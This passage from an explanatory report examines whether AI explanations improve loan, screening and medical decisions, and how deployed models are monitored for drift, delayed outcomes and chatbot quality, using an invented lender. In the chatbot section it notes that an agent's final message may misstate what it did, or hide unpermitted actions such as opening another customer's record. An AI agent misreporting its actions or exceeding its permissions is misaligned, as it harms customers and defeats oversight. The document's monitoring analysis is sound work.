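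The time limit probably contributed to the result. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so most people could not have read them all in two and a half minutes, let alone checked them against the application. A loan officer with 20 minutes per case might use a rationale differently. The standard of quality was also the opinion of a few experts, because nobody yet knows which start-ups will succeed. The lender will eventually know which borrowers repaid, so it could run a better test of its own.

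### More reliance without more accuracy

The same pattern appeared in an experiment whose questions had objectively right answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether people in old census records earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and these were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

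Average accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the model significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. They relied on the model less when the explanation was in the extremely persuasive style than when it was neutral, perhaps because they found that style unconvincing. It also slowed them down.

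Participants learned the right answer after every case, so they had a good chance to discover when the model was unreliable. The lender's officers must wait a year for that feedback. But the participants were not professionals, and their pay of $5 gave them little reason to check the advice carefully.

Reliance on a model can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the lender tests this by having loan officers review 200 old loans whose outcomes it already knows, and the credit model is wrong about 40 of them.

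| Invented test of 200 old loans | Score alone | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors that officers correct | 12 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Correct model results that officers overturn | 8 of 160 | 4 of 160 |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 94% |
| Correct final decisions | 164 of 200 (82%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

The reasons prevent four bad overrides and four good ones. A manager who looked only at agreement would conclude that the reasons had helped officers understand the model, while one who looked only at accuracy would conclude that they had no effect. To see both effects, the lender has to count good and bad overrides separately. It should also separate bad loans approved from good loans refused, because the two cost it different amounts.

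Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations that list the most important inputs also often failed to improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions alone achieved. A 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues is closer to the lender's business because professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions. The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Adding a model's score made them less accurate, and explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP recovered only some of the lost accuracy. If the lender's analysts behaved the same way, the lender would do better to let them study a flagged case before they saw the score.

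Explanations have also helped in some studies. Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. People who read the stories understood the kind of reasoning behind the credit model's outputs much better than people who read the raw scores, but were no more or less likely to agree with the AI. Better understanding may be enough for a validator, even if it doesn't improve a loan officer's decisions.

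A medical study suggests that explanations can also help people judge when they might be wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and members of the public judged images of skin conditions. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but the doctors' confidence more closely matched whether they were right. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can send those patients to a specialist. The lender could benefit in the same way if its officers passed doubtful cases to a senior colleague, but not if they had to decide every case themselves.

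Officers might get much of this benefit from an uncertainty range for each score, which is simpler than an explanation. Marusich and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. The range would probably take the lender's data scientist less time to build and test than a full set of reasons.

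### Who looks at explanations

In all these experiments, people saw the explanation whether they wanted it or not. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, let people choose whether to see one. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises the resulting December 2025 paper. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI system as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available.

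Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than the others to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew that it might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading in general.

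Chan's results suggest that the lender should not rely on its loan officers to notice discrimination, because they might never open the explanation that would reveal it, particularly if their bonuses depend on repayment. A validator whose pay doesn't depend on lending has less reason to avoid it. Showing officers the explanation by default would solve the avoidance, but they might then defer to it, as the MIT Solve screeners did.

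A second experiment tested whether people know what an explanation is worth. Participants considered a loan that an AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

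Learning that the gap was harmless should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants could now dismiss the high-risk label if the gap had caused it, but not if something else had, and they couldn't tell which was true without the explanation. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter guided them through the reasoning.

The lender therefore can't set its explanation budget by asking officers whether they find reasons useful, since they may undervalue reasons in the cases where they would help. The experiment also suggests that explanations help when they identify a fact that people can compare with information the AI system lacks. Chan's explanation identified such a fact about the borrower, whereas GPT-4's rationales at MIT Solve were arguments for a conclusion. A loan officer who has spoken to an applicant often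 has that kind of information, but will benefit only if the software correctly identifies what the model relied on. Chan measured what people would pay, not how well they then lent, so the benefit for real loan officers remains a reasonable guess.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

If explanations so often fail to improve decisions, a company could spend the money on testing instead. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it did. Other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out in trials to be useless or harmful. London concludes that accuracy demonstrated in careful tests should count for more than an explanation. Cassie Kozyrkov, then at Google, made a similar case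 in *Explainable AI won't deliver* (2018). She would rather board a spaceship that has flown safely for years, though nobody understands how it works, than one that comes with all the equations describing how it works but has never flown.

The MIT Solve experiment supports London and Kozyrkov in two ways. First, recommendations without rationales improved decisions even though the screeners did not know how GPT-4 reached them. Second, the researchers needed a test to discover that the rationales were doing harm, because each one read well on its own and the problem appeared only in a count of wrong rejections over thousands of decisions.

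The argument is weaker when the available tests leave out some of the people the model will assess. A drug trial can assign patients to treatment at random, but the lender has repayment records only for applicants it accepted. Suppose that in past years its officers telephoned every applicant with an irregular income and accepted only the most reliable. The records would show that borrowers with irregular incomes repay unusually well. A model trained on those records would give such applicants a low estimated risk, and it would pass a test on past loans because those loans came from the same hand-picked group. An explanation showing that irregular income lowers the estimated risk would surprise an experienced officer, who might remember the calls. Testing could also uncover the mistake, but only if the lender accepted some of these applicants without calling them and waited a year to see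 who defaulted.

A 2026 reply in the journal *Minds and Machines* argues that explanations do improve outcomes, through oversight and accountability. Most experts on a 2025 panel would agree. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 specialists to respond to the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems," and 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

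Their main reason was that oversight depends on explanation. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that people who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions will rubber-stamp them. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW pointed out that explanations also help developers find faults, regulators check compliance and business leaders manage risk. Others valued explanation for fairness and due process, whether or not it improves oversight.

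Some panellists were more doubtful. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because current systems are so complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that strong oversight and subject knowledge must replace explanation where it is impossible. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank wanted companies to specify what needs explaining, to whom and why. The vote shows what experienced people believe, but none of them had to provide evidence that explanations improve oversight.

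The experiments do not support the general claim about rubber-stamping. At MIT Solve, people's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 54% to 73% when they saw its recommendation alone, and by only two more points when they also saw a rationale. More of their rejections were wrong when they had the rationale, but removing it would not have restored independent judgement, because most of the deference came from seeing the AI's answer before deciding.

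Because of this, changing when reviewers see the AI's recommendation may improve oversight more than changing the explanation. Several MIT Solve screeners suggested in interviews that they should form an opinion before seeing the recommendation, although this would take more time and effort. According to Okoone, the researchers also propose other designs, which they have not yet tested, such as giving reasons both for and against a proposal or stating how uncertain the model is. They think rationales could also be useful in fraud detection and compliance work, where the company may want a push towards caution. More caution would suit the lender's fraud model only if blocking an honest customer costs the lender much less than missing a fraud.

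The experiments provide little evidence about oversight by specialists, because no participant did a validator's job. A validator looks at patterns across thousands of decisions, has days instead of minutes, and is under no pressure to accept or reject a particular applicant. The irregular-income example suggests that explanations could be more useful to a validator than to a loan officer, but there is less evidence for this than for the finding that rationales increase reliance.

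Chan's experiment gives some indirect support to the argument that explanations improve accountability. People with a financial interest in repayment avoided explanations that might involve race and gender, which suggests that they expected the information to make their preferred decision harder to defend. An explanation that someone else is certain to read could therefore influence a loan officer's decisions even if the officer never opens it. The experiment didn't include such a reader, so the size of this effect is unknown. The panel allows for the possibility that explanations will fail, and advises companies to compare how often people reject AI outputs in practice with how often they did in testing, and to beware of "explainability theater", or explanations that exist only for show.

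### Contesting a decision

A refused applicant has a reason to want an explanation even if explanations don't improve decisions on average. The lender's tests may show that the credit model is right about most people, but they can't show whether it was right about that applicant. The applicant also can't trust the lender's testing the way a patient might trust a drug trial, because patients and doctors both want the treatment to work, whereas the lender loses little by refusing a few reliable borrowers along with the risky ones.

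Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology company e& told MIT Sloan Management Review that explanations enable people to understand and challenge automated decisions about them. Many countries give people some legal right to do so, though the law varies. A company can offer a second review without explaining its decision, but an applicant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal doesn't know what evidence to send. If the refusal letter gives missed payments as the reason, someone who has never missed one will realise that the record is wrong and can send bank statements to prove it.

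None of the experiments with loan officers, screeners or doctors tests this argument, because the participants were judging other people's cases. Asking applicants whether they like their letters would not test it either, because Shymanski and colleagues found in 2025 that people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. A clear letter that gives the wrong reason might do well in a customer survey and still lead applicants to look for the wrong documents.

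The lender could instead count how many refusals it reverses after applicants correct their records. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 people it refuses each month have an error on file that changed the decision. The lender would send some refused applicants a letter with a general reason and others a letter with the specific one. If general letters led 2 of the 40 to get the error corrected and specific letters led 10, sending everyone specific letters would correct eight more decisions a month. Those errors would probably never have shown up in the lender's accuracy figures, which cover only accepted applicants.

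## How a deployed model is monitored

Monitoring covers much more than accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, from academic papers to the websites of monitoring tools, and divides the work into six stages: deciding what to watch, collecting data, detecting problems, notifying people, finding the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and sends the alerts. People still do most of the work of deciding what to watch and finding causes, so a company that buys a monitoring tool needs staff for both.

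### Expected behaviour, records and a baseline

Work on monitoring begins before release, when the team writes down how the model should behave. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, advise teams to state the outcomes they want, proxies they can measure early, and guardrails, which are limits the system must stay within. For the credit model, the outcome might be a default rate of about 5%. An early proxy might be the share of borrowers who miss a payment within three months, and a guardrail might limit the difference in refusal rates between age groups. Jönsson and colleagues treat all such thresholds as provisional, because a company learns how valuable a system is only when people use it.

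For each application, the lender stores the inputs exactly as the model received them, the model's version, the estimated risk, the decision, any override, and an identifier that will link the loan to its repayment record a year later. If the log leaves out the version, nobody can tell whether a jump in refusals came from different applicants or a different model. Storing the reasons for each refusal is also useful, since a change in the most common reasons can be an early warning.

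Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers that a company could watch: data preparation, the model, the steps of an AI agent, the servers, and the business process that uses the output. None of their 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. This matters because a fault often starts in one layer and becomes visible in another. If a credit bureau changed its file format, a lender using those files might first notice a rise in refusals and blame the model.

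The lender also needs a baseline to compare new data with. It could use the data on which it developed the model, but that gets out of date. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran several drift measures on 1.37 million loans that the US company Lending Club made over 11 years, always comparing them with the same early period. In the later years, ordinary change was enough to push the combined warning score to its maximum, where it could no longer signal a new problem. A rolling baseline, such as the previous quarter, avoids this but can miss slow change, because each quarter looks much like the one before. The lender could keep both baselines.

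### Three ways the data can change

Drift can take the form of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs X, written P(X), or concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given those inputs. Until the outcome labels arrive, a monitoring team can directly observe only covariate shift.

A model's recorded inputs can also change when the people they describe have not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because subscribers have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave, or because a join (the step that matches records from two tables) has failed and the software has filled the gaps with zeros. The model's inputs look the same either way, but the company may need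 to retrain the model in the first case and needs to repair the join in the second.

Sometimes the records are correct but no longer mean what they did. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everyone's file. Many people's estimated risk rises, although nobody has become less likely to repay.

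### The population stability index

Banks most often measure a change in the mix of applicants or borrowers with the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort people into bins, such as bands of income or of estimated risk, and compare the share in each bin with the share in the baseline:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the invented lender sorts its accepted borrowers into three bands of estimated risk.

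| Risk band (invented borrowers) | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

This result calls for no action under the customary thresholds. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace those thresholds to an example that Lewis gave in 1994. In that example, a PSI below 0.10 meant the population still resembled the original, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 called for some investigation, and a higher value suggested the model might need rebuilding. Some companies use 0.2 as the alarm level, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people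 apply such rules without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

Both rates depend heavily on the number of people, but the thresholds don't change with it. With ten equal bins and only 100 borrowers, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 in roughly one month out of three. In a portfolio of a million borrowers, the shift in the table would put 100,000 more people in the high-risk band, and the PSI would still be 0.063. Potgieter and colleagues propose a similar measure whose thresholds depend on the sample size and the number of bins.

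Even with better thresholds, the PSI would not measure harm. Suppose 2% of the lender's low-risk borrowers default, 5% of those in the middle band and 12.5% of those in the high-risk band. The default rate is then 5% for the reference mix and 6.05% for the live mix. The 1994 thresholds would dismiss this shift, but it adds about 63 defaults to each month's 6,000 loans. If the shares had moved in the opposite direction, from 40, 30 and 30% to 50, 30 and 20%, defaults would have fallen by the same amount, but the PSI would still be 0.063 because it does not depend on the direction of the shift.

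The model may still be working correctly. It put the additional risky borrowers in the high-risk band, and borrowers in each band default at the predicted rate. The lender has riskier customers and may want to charge more or lend less, but retraining the model would not help.

The PSI for the score can also be low when the inputs have shifted a lot. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one input may raise estimated risk while another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged. The lender should therefore calculate the PSI for each important input as well as for the score.

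No version of the index responds to a change in the relation between inputs and defaults. In one test, Solozobov altered the outcomes of the Lending Club loans but not the inputs, and none of his four measures changed. That result was certain in advance, because none of the measures uses outcomes, but it shows that a dashboard can display no warnings even when the relation between inputs and defaults has changed.

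### Waiting for outcomes

Once labels arrive, the lender can check performance directly. If the model gave 100 borrowers an average risk of 5%, about five of them should have defaulted a year later. The lender should also check that the borrowers who defaulted had higher risk scores than those who repaid, because a model can predict the right number of defaults and still be wrong about who will default.

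The delay in getting labels limits what these checks can do. Solozobov puts it at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that went off when a model's precision fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off shortly after the model began to deteriorate. It went off several steps later when labels were a week late, and never when they were a month late. However, the simulation covered only about five weeks, so the alarm had almost no time to work with the month-late labels, and the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

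Even labels that arrive promptly can mislead if the outcome becomes more or less common. Suppose the lender's fraud model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest cases. Among 10,000 cases with 100 frauds, it flags 80 frauds and 198 honest cases, so 29% of its flags are right. If the number of frauds halves, the model still tells fraud from honest cases as well as before, but it flags 40 frauds and 199 honest cases, so only 17% of its flags are right.

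To avoid such false alarms, Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, separately track the share of frauds the model catches and the share of honest cases it clears. Neither rate depends on how common fraud is, provided the nature of the frauds hasn't changed. In their tests, an alarm based on these rates raised no excess false alarms when only the frequency of the outcome changed. They also warn about short periods in which a rare outcome doesn't occur. In a week without fraud, for example, the share of frauds caught is zero divided by zero. If software reports this as 0% or 100%, the dashboard shows a sudden, meaningless jump, so they recommend reporting no value.

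Refused applicants are a harder problem than late labels, because the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid. Suppose the credit model becomes too strict with self-employed people and starts refusing many sound borrowers. The default rate among accepted borrowers stays at 5% or even falls, so every performance check looks good even though the lender is losing customers and the people it refuses are harmed most.

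Prati and de Faria fill in a missing outcome with the model's own probability until the real outcome is known. A loan with an estimated risk of 0.10 counts as one tenth of a default and nine tenths of a repayment. On real data, this recovered some of the information missing because of late outcomes, but the correction was only partial for several measures. The method's error depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Nobody can check that accuracy for refused applicants, so the lender would be testing the model's estimates for them against those same estimates.

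The lender can get direct evidence of whether refused applicants would repay only by lending to some of them. If it approved a random 1% of them, it would make 40 such loans a month, or 480 a year. If a fifth defaulted, the lender could estimate the default rate of the whole refused group to within about four percentage points. It would also have 96 defaults on its books, and those borrowers would have debts they could not repay. A lender might reasonably limit the experiment to small loans and to applicants just above the cut-off.

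### Estimating performance without labels

While it waits, the lender can estimate how well the model is doing. The simplest method is to add up the model's risk estimates. If they sum to 360 for one month's 6,000 loans, the lender should expect 360 defaults, or 6%. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the borrowers with an estimated risk of 10% do default, and likewise for every other level of risk.

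Importance weighting starts instead from old loans with known outcomes and gives more weight to those whose borrowers resemble current ones. Each loan's weight is its risk band's live share divided by that band's reference share. In the table, this gives an old low-risk loan a weight of 0.8, a medium-risk loan 1 and a high-risk loan 1.5. The weighted default rate is 6.05%, the same as before. With dozens of inputs instead of three bands, software has to estimate the weights, and the estimates become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

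Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024). Their method recalibrates the model's probabilities on old cases, weighted to resemble the current ones. They tested it on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets, in batches of 2,000 people, and measured errors in units of the ordinary random variation between batches. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.62 units. Their method reduced this to 0.97, close to the 0.8 or so that chance alone would produce if performance were stable. Simple importance weighting gave 1.04 and adding up calibrated probabilities gave 1.08, so the basic methods achieved most of the improvement. Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

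Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that averaging a model's confidence to estimate its performance beat more complex methods in many cases, but that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case.

All these methods assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If rents rise and 6% of borrowers start to default instead of 5%, the model's estimates for the same kinds of borrowers stay the same, so the lender still expects 300 defaults a month but gets 360. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that estimates based on a model's confidence typically overstate performance when the relation changes.

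More data without labels would not solve the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a proof that the same unlabelled data can be consistent with two different error rates. For example, the lender might see more applicants with heavy debts because its advertising has reached more of them, in which case they default as often as before. The increase might also occur because more people in general are heading for default, and people heading for default tend to have heavy debts. These explanations imply different error rates, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one will be wrong under the other.

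Leest and colleagues measured how much error a wrong assumption causes in estimates of the model's performance in the streaming example. They simulated a fall in real listening, a failed join that set listening to zero for half of the subscribers, and both together. In each case they estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed departures and false alarms, and compared the estimate with the true value.

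| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Assume that people changed (importance weighting) | Assume that records changed (optimal transport) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening really fell | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each current record with an old one and keeps the old record's outcome, assuming that only the way the data is recorded has changed. Each method did well when its assumption held, but otherwise the company would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

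They propose recording faults where they occur, for example by having the software log every failed join, and then reproducing them on old data. If the lender loses a credit-bureau field for a third of its applicants, it can blank out the same field for a third of last year's borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and run the model again. The fall in accuracy shows how urgent the repair is. A short delay in updating one input may do much more harm than the loss of a whole table. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, handling the two sources of change separately generally gave better estimates. The method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and defaults, and it covers only faults that the company's systems are set up to record.

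### How small a change the lender can detect

Suppose the true default rate rises from 5% to 6%. Some months will have more defaults than others by chance, so the lender needs enough completed loans to tell a real rise from bad luck. The number is:

n = [ z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate, 0.05, and p₁ is the new one, 0.06. In a test for a rise only, a z₁ of 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and a z₂ of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.06. The required sample is about 3,100 loans.

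The lender makes 6,000 loans a month, so it needs about half a month of lending. Only 300 of those loans go to a group that makes up 5% of borrowers, such as people over 70, so the lender needs more than ten months for that group.

| Default rate rises from 5% to | Completed loans needed | Lending time, all borrowers | Lending time, a group of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 | half a month | 10 months |
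| 7% | 820 | 4 days | 2.7 months |
| 10% | 150 | under a day | half a month |

None of these figures includes the 12-month wait for outcomes. The lender would notice a rise in the small group's default rate from 5% to 6% about 22 months after it began. By then the lender would have made about 6,700 loans to the group, with 67 more defaults than at the old rate. The calculation also assumes that the lender knows the old rate exactly. If the lender had to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample would need about 6,400 loans.

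An early proxy can shorten both parts of the delay. Suppose that 15% of borrowers miss a payment in their first three months, and that when defaults rise by a fifth, this share does too, to 18%. Because missed payments are more common than defaults, the lender needs only about 920 loans to notice the change. For the small group, that takes three months of lending and a three-month wait, or six months in total instead of 22. The gain depends on missed payments rising in step with defaults, which the lender can check on past loans. Looking for such a proxy may be one of the best uses of a data scientist's spare month.

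### False alarms

False alarms become frequent when a company runs dozens of checks, even if each has only a 5% chance of one. If the lender makes 40 such checks a month across its inputs, customer groups and systems, it should expect an average of two false alarms a month when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Related inputs tend to move together, so in practice the false alarms would come in clusters, but the average would still be two.

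The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, and the chance of any false alarm in a month is at most 5%. This makes each check less sensitive, so noticing a rise in defaults from 5% to 6% would take about 7,400 completed loans instead of 3,100. For the group that makes up 5% of borrowers, that would take two years of lending instead of ten months. A lender that adds checks on trivial inputs therefore either gets more false alarms or becomes slower to notice problems in the groups it cares about.

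Large samples cause the opposite problem, because real but unimportant changes set off alarms. With 10,000 applications a month, a rise in the share of students from 20% to 21% would be statistically significant but would hardly affect defaults. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every drift test gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in practice. It makes more sense to decide first how large a change would matter, and then to raise an alert only when a change is probably at least that large.

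The balance between false alarms and missed faults should depend on the consequences of each. An unnecessary investigation of the credit model might take a data scientist two days, whereas a missed fault could affect thousands of applicants. It is therefore reasonable to accept some false alarms on the most material model and far fewer on the others. Staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them. Naveed and colleagues list badly set thresholds among the problems practitioners report at this stage.

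### From an alert to a response

Companies struggle most with finding the cause of a problem. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 31 reported difficulty locating a fault among the connected parts of a system, more than reported any other problem. The lender's staff can start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They can compare a few original files with the inputs that the model received, and check whether anyone has released a new version of the software. They can then check whether the change affects all applicants or only those from one branch, website or advertising campaign. If the data are sound and the mix of applicants has not changed, a rise in missed payments points to a change in the relation between applicants' data and repayment.

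The right response depends on the cause. A broken data feed needs repair, and retraining the model before then would teach it to rely on faulty data. A lasting change in the mix of applicants may justify retraining or recalibration, because the old data contain too few people like the new applicants.

A change in the relation between inputs and defaults is harder to deal with. The lender's most recent complete set of outcomes comes from loans it made a year ago, so a model retrained today would learn last year's relation. Until newer outcomes arrive, the lender can only restrict how it uses the model. It might lower the maximum acceptable risk from 0.20 to 0.15, or send borderline applications to loan officers. Solozobov proposes a scale of such responses, from more manual review to a return to an earlier version. To be able to withdraw the model altogether, the lender should keep an older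 scorecard working and have enough officers who can decide cases without a score.

### Chatbots and agents

The lender's chatbot has no repayment record to check its answers against, but staff can still log each question, the answer, the version of the language model, the response time and the cost. Many chatbots also search a company's documents before answering, in which case the log should include the passages they found. If a customer gets the wrong late-payment fee, staff can check the logged passages to see whether the search found an old price list, which they can fix by updating the list, or the model misread the current one, which needs a different fix.

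Some signs of quality come from customers. Jönsson and colleagues mention the share of enquiries that a system handles without staff, how long each enquiry takes, how accurate the system's citations are and how it refuses requests. These figures can mislead, since a customer who gives up in frustration also counts as an enquiry handled without staff. To help find such cases, the lender could check how many customers phone about the same matter within a few days.

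Software can also score the text for relevance, toxicity, compliance with company policy and agreement with the documents. Some of these checks run before the customer sees the answer and can block it or remove personal data. The lender should also put the same few hundred test questions to the chatbot every week, asking each one several times. The supplier may update the language model, and a fixed set of questions makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in what customers ask.

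If the lender allowed the chatbot to look up accounts and change payment dates, it would become an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using other software. Its final message would not be a reliable record of what it had done. Naveed and colleagues point out that a correct answer can follow an unsafe action, and that an agent can repeat steps, call the wrong tool or leave a task half finished. A log of an agent's work therefore has to include every step, every use of a tool and the result. If the agent tells a customer that it has moved a payment to the 15th, the lender needs to know whether the date in the account changed, whether the agent opened any other customer's record, and whether it had permission to make the change.

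No team can read every conversation, so companies often have a language model, called the judge, grade the chatbot's answers. The judge might rate how well each answer agrees with the documents on a scale from 1 to 5. If it cannot see the customer's account, it can't tell whether the chatbot stated the right balance and may give an answer a high score because it sounds confident. If the judge and the chatbot use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. A new version of the judge can also change the scores when the chatbot has not changed, so the lender should record the judge's version and run the old and new versions on the same past conversations before switching.

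Even a fairly good judge gives a distorted count when failures are rare. Suppose the invented lender's chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month and gives a seriously wrong answer in 2% of them, or 400. The judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations, so it flags 320 bad conversations and 980 good ones, or 1,300 in total. A manager who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the flagged share would rise only to 8%, which would look like a minor change on a dashboard.

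The lender can correct the count if it knows the judge's error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true failure rate of 2%. The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If staff thought that rate was 4% instead of 5%, they would calculate a failure rate of 3.3%.

People therefore have to grade some conversations themselves. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. Reading flagged conversations is an efficient way to learn what is going wrong, since about one in four contains a real failure, but it doesn't show staff what the judge missed. The other 18,700 conversations contain 80 undetected failures, so a reviewer who read 300 of them would expect to find about one. The lender could estimate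 the detection rate more quickly by inserting known errors, such as a wrong fee or another customer's balance, into old conversations and counting how many the judge flags. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so staff should also add every confirmed customer complaint to the test set.

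## How well monitoring works in practice

Detectors can do well in simulations and on old datasets without helping the companies that install them. Few researchers have studied whether companies that monitor their models find failures sooner or do less harm. The evidence suggests that companies get alerts fairly easily but struggle to find the cause and fix it. Monitoring can also fail because nobody looks at records that already contain the answer.

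### Few tests on live systems

In a November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues noted how each source's claims had been tested. Sixteen sources report practitioners' experiences. The other 78 present a monitoring method or tool, and more than half of those include no formal evaluation.

| Evidence that the method or tool works | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
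| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Tests offline or in controlled settings | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the "other sources" are the websites of monitoring tools, which tend to give usage figures instead of test results. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports having monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures are not evidence that the tools catch faults. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 relevant sources are tool websites. The invented lender would have little besides vendors' claims to help it choose a product to monitor its chatbot.

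Buyers cannot tell a good monitoring tool from a bad one on the published evidence. Existing evaluations mostly measure technical performance, and few examine whether monitoring helped the staff who used it or improved business results. These gaps don't show that the tools fail, and vendors may have unpublished test results. The review also excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so it provides little evidence about purely academic research.

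The lender can get better evidence by testing its own monitoring. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing faults to see whether a monitoring system can trace them to their origin. An engineer could swap two columns of applicants' data in a copy of the credit system without telling the monitoring team. The lender would record when the first alert arrived, when someone identified the swapped columns, and when the system was working again. If the alert took an hour and the diagnosis two weeks, a faster detector would be a poor use of money.

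### From an alert to a repair

Software helps much less after an alert than before it. Almost all the automatic responses in the review are either guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable chatbot output, or retraining. Both carry out an action that someone chose in advance, without diagnosing what went wrong, so a person still has to investigate unanticipated failures and decide what to do.

Tools and research also concentrate on detection. Naveed and colleagues counted how many sources report each of 19 problems and how many address each one at least in part.

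| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 |
| Late or missing outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
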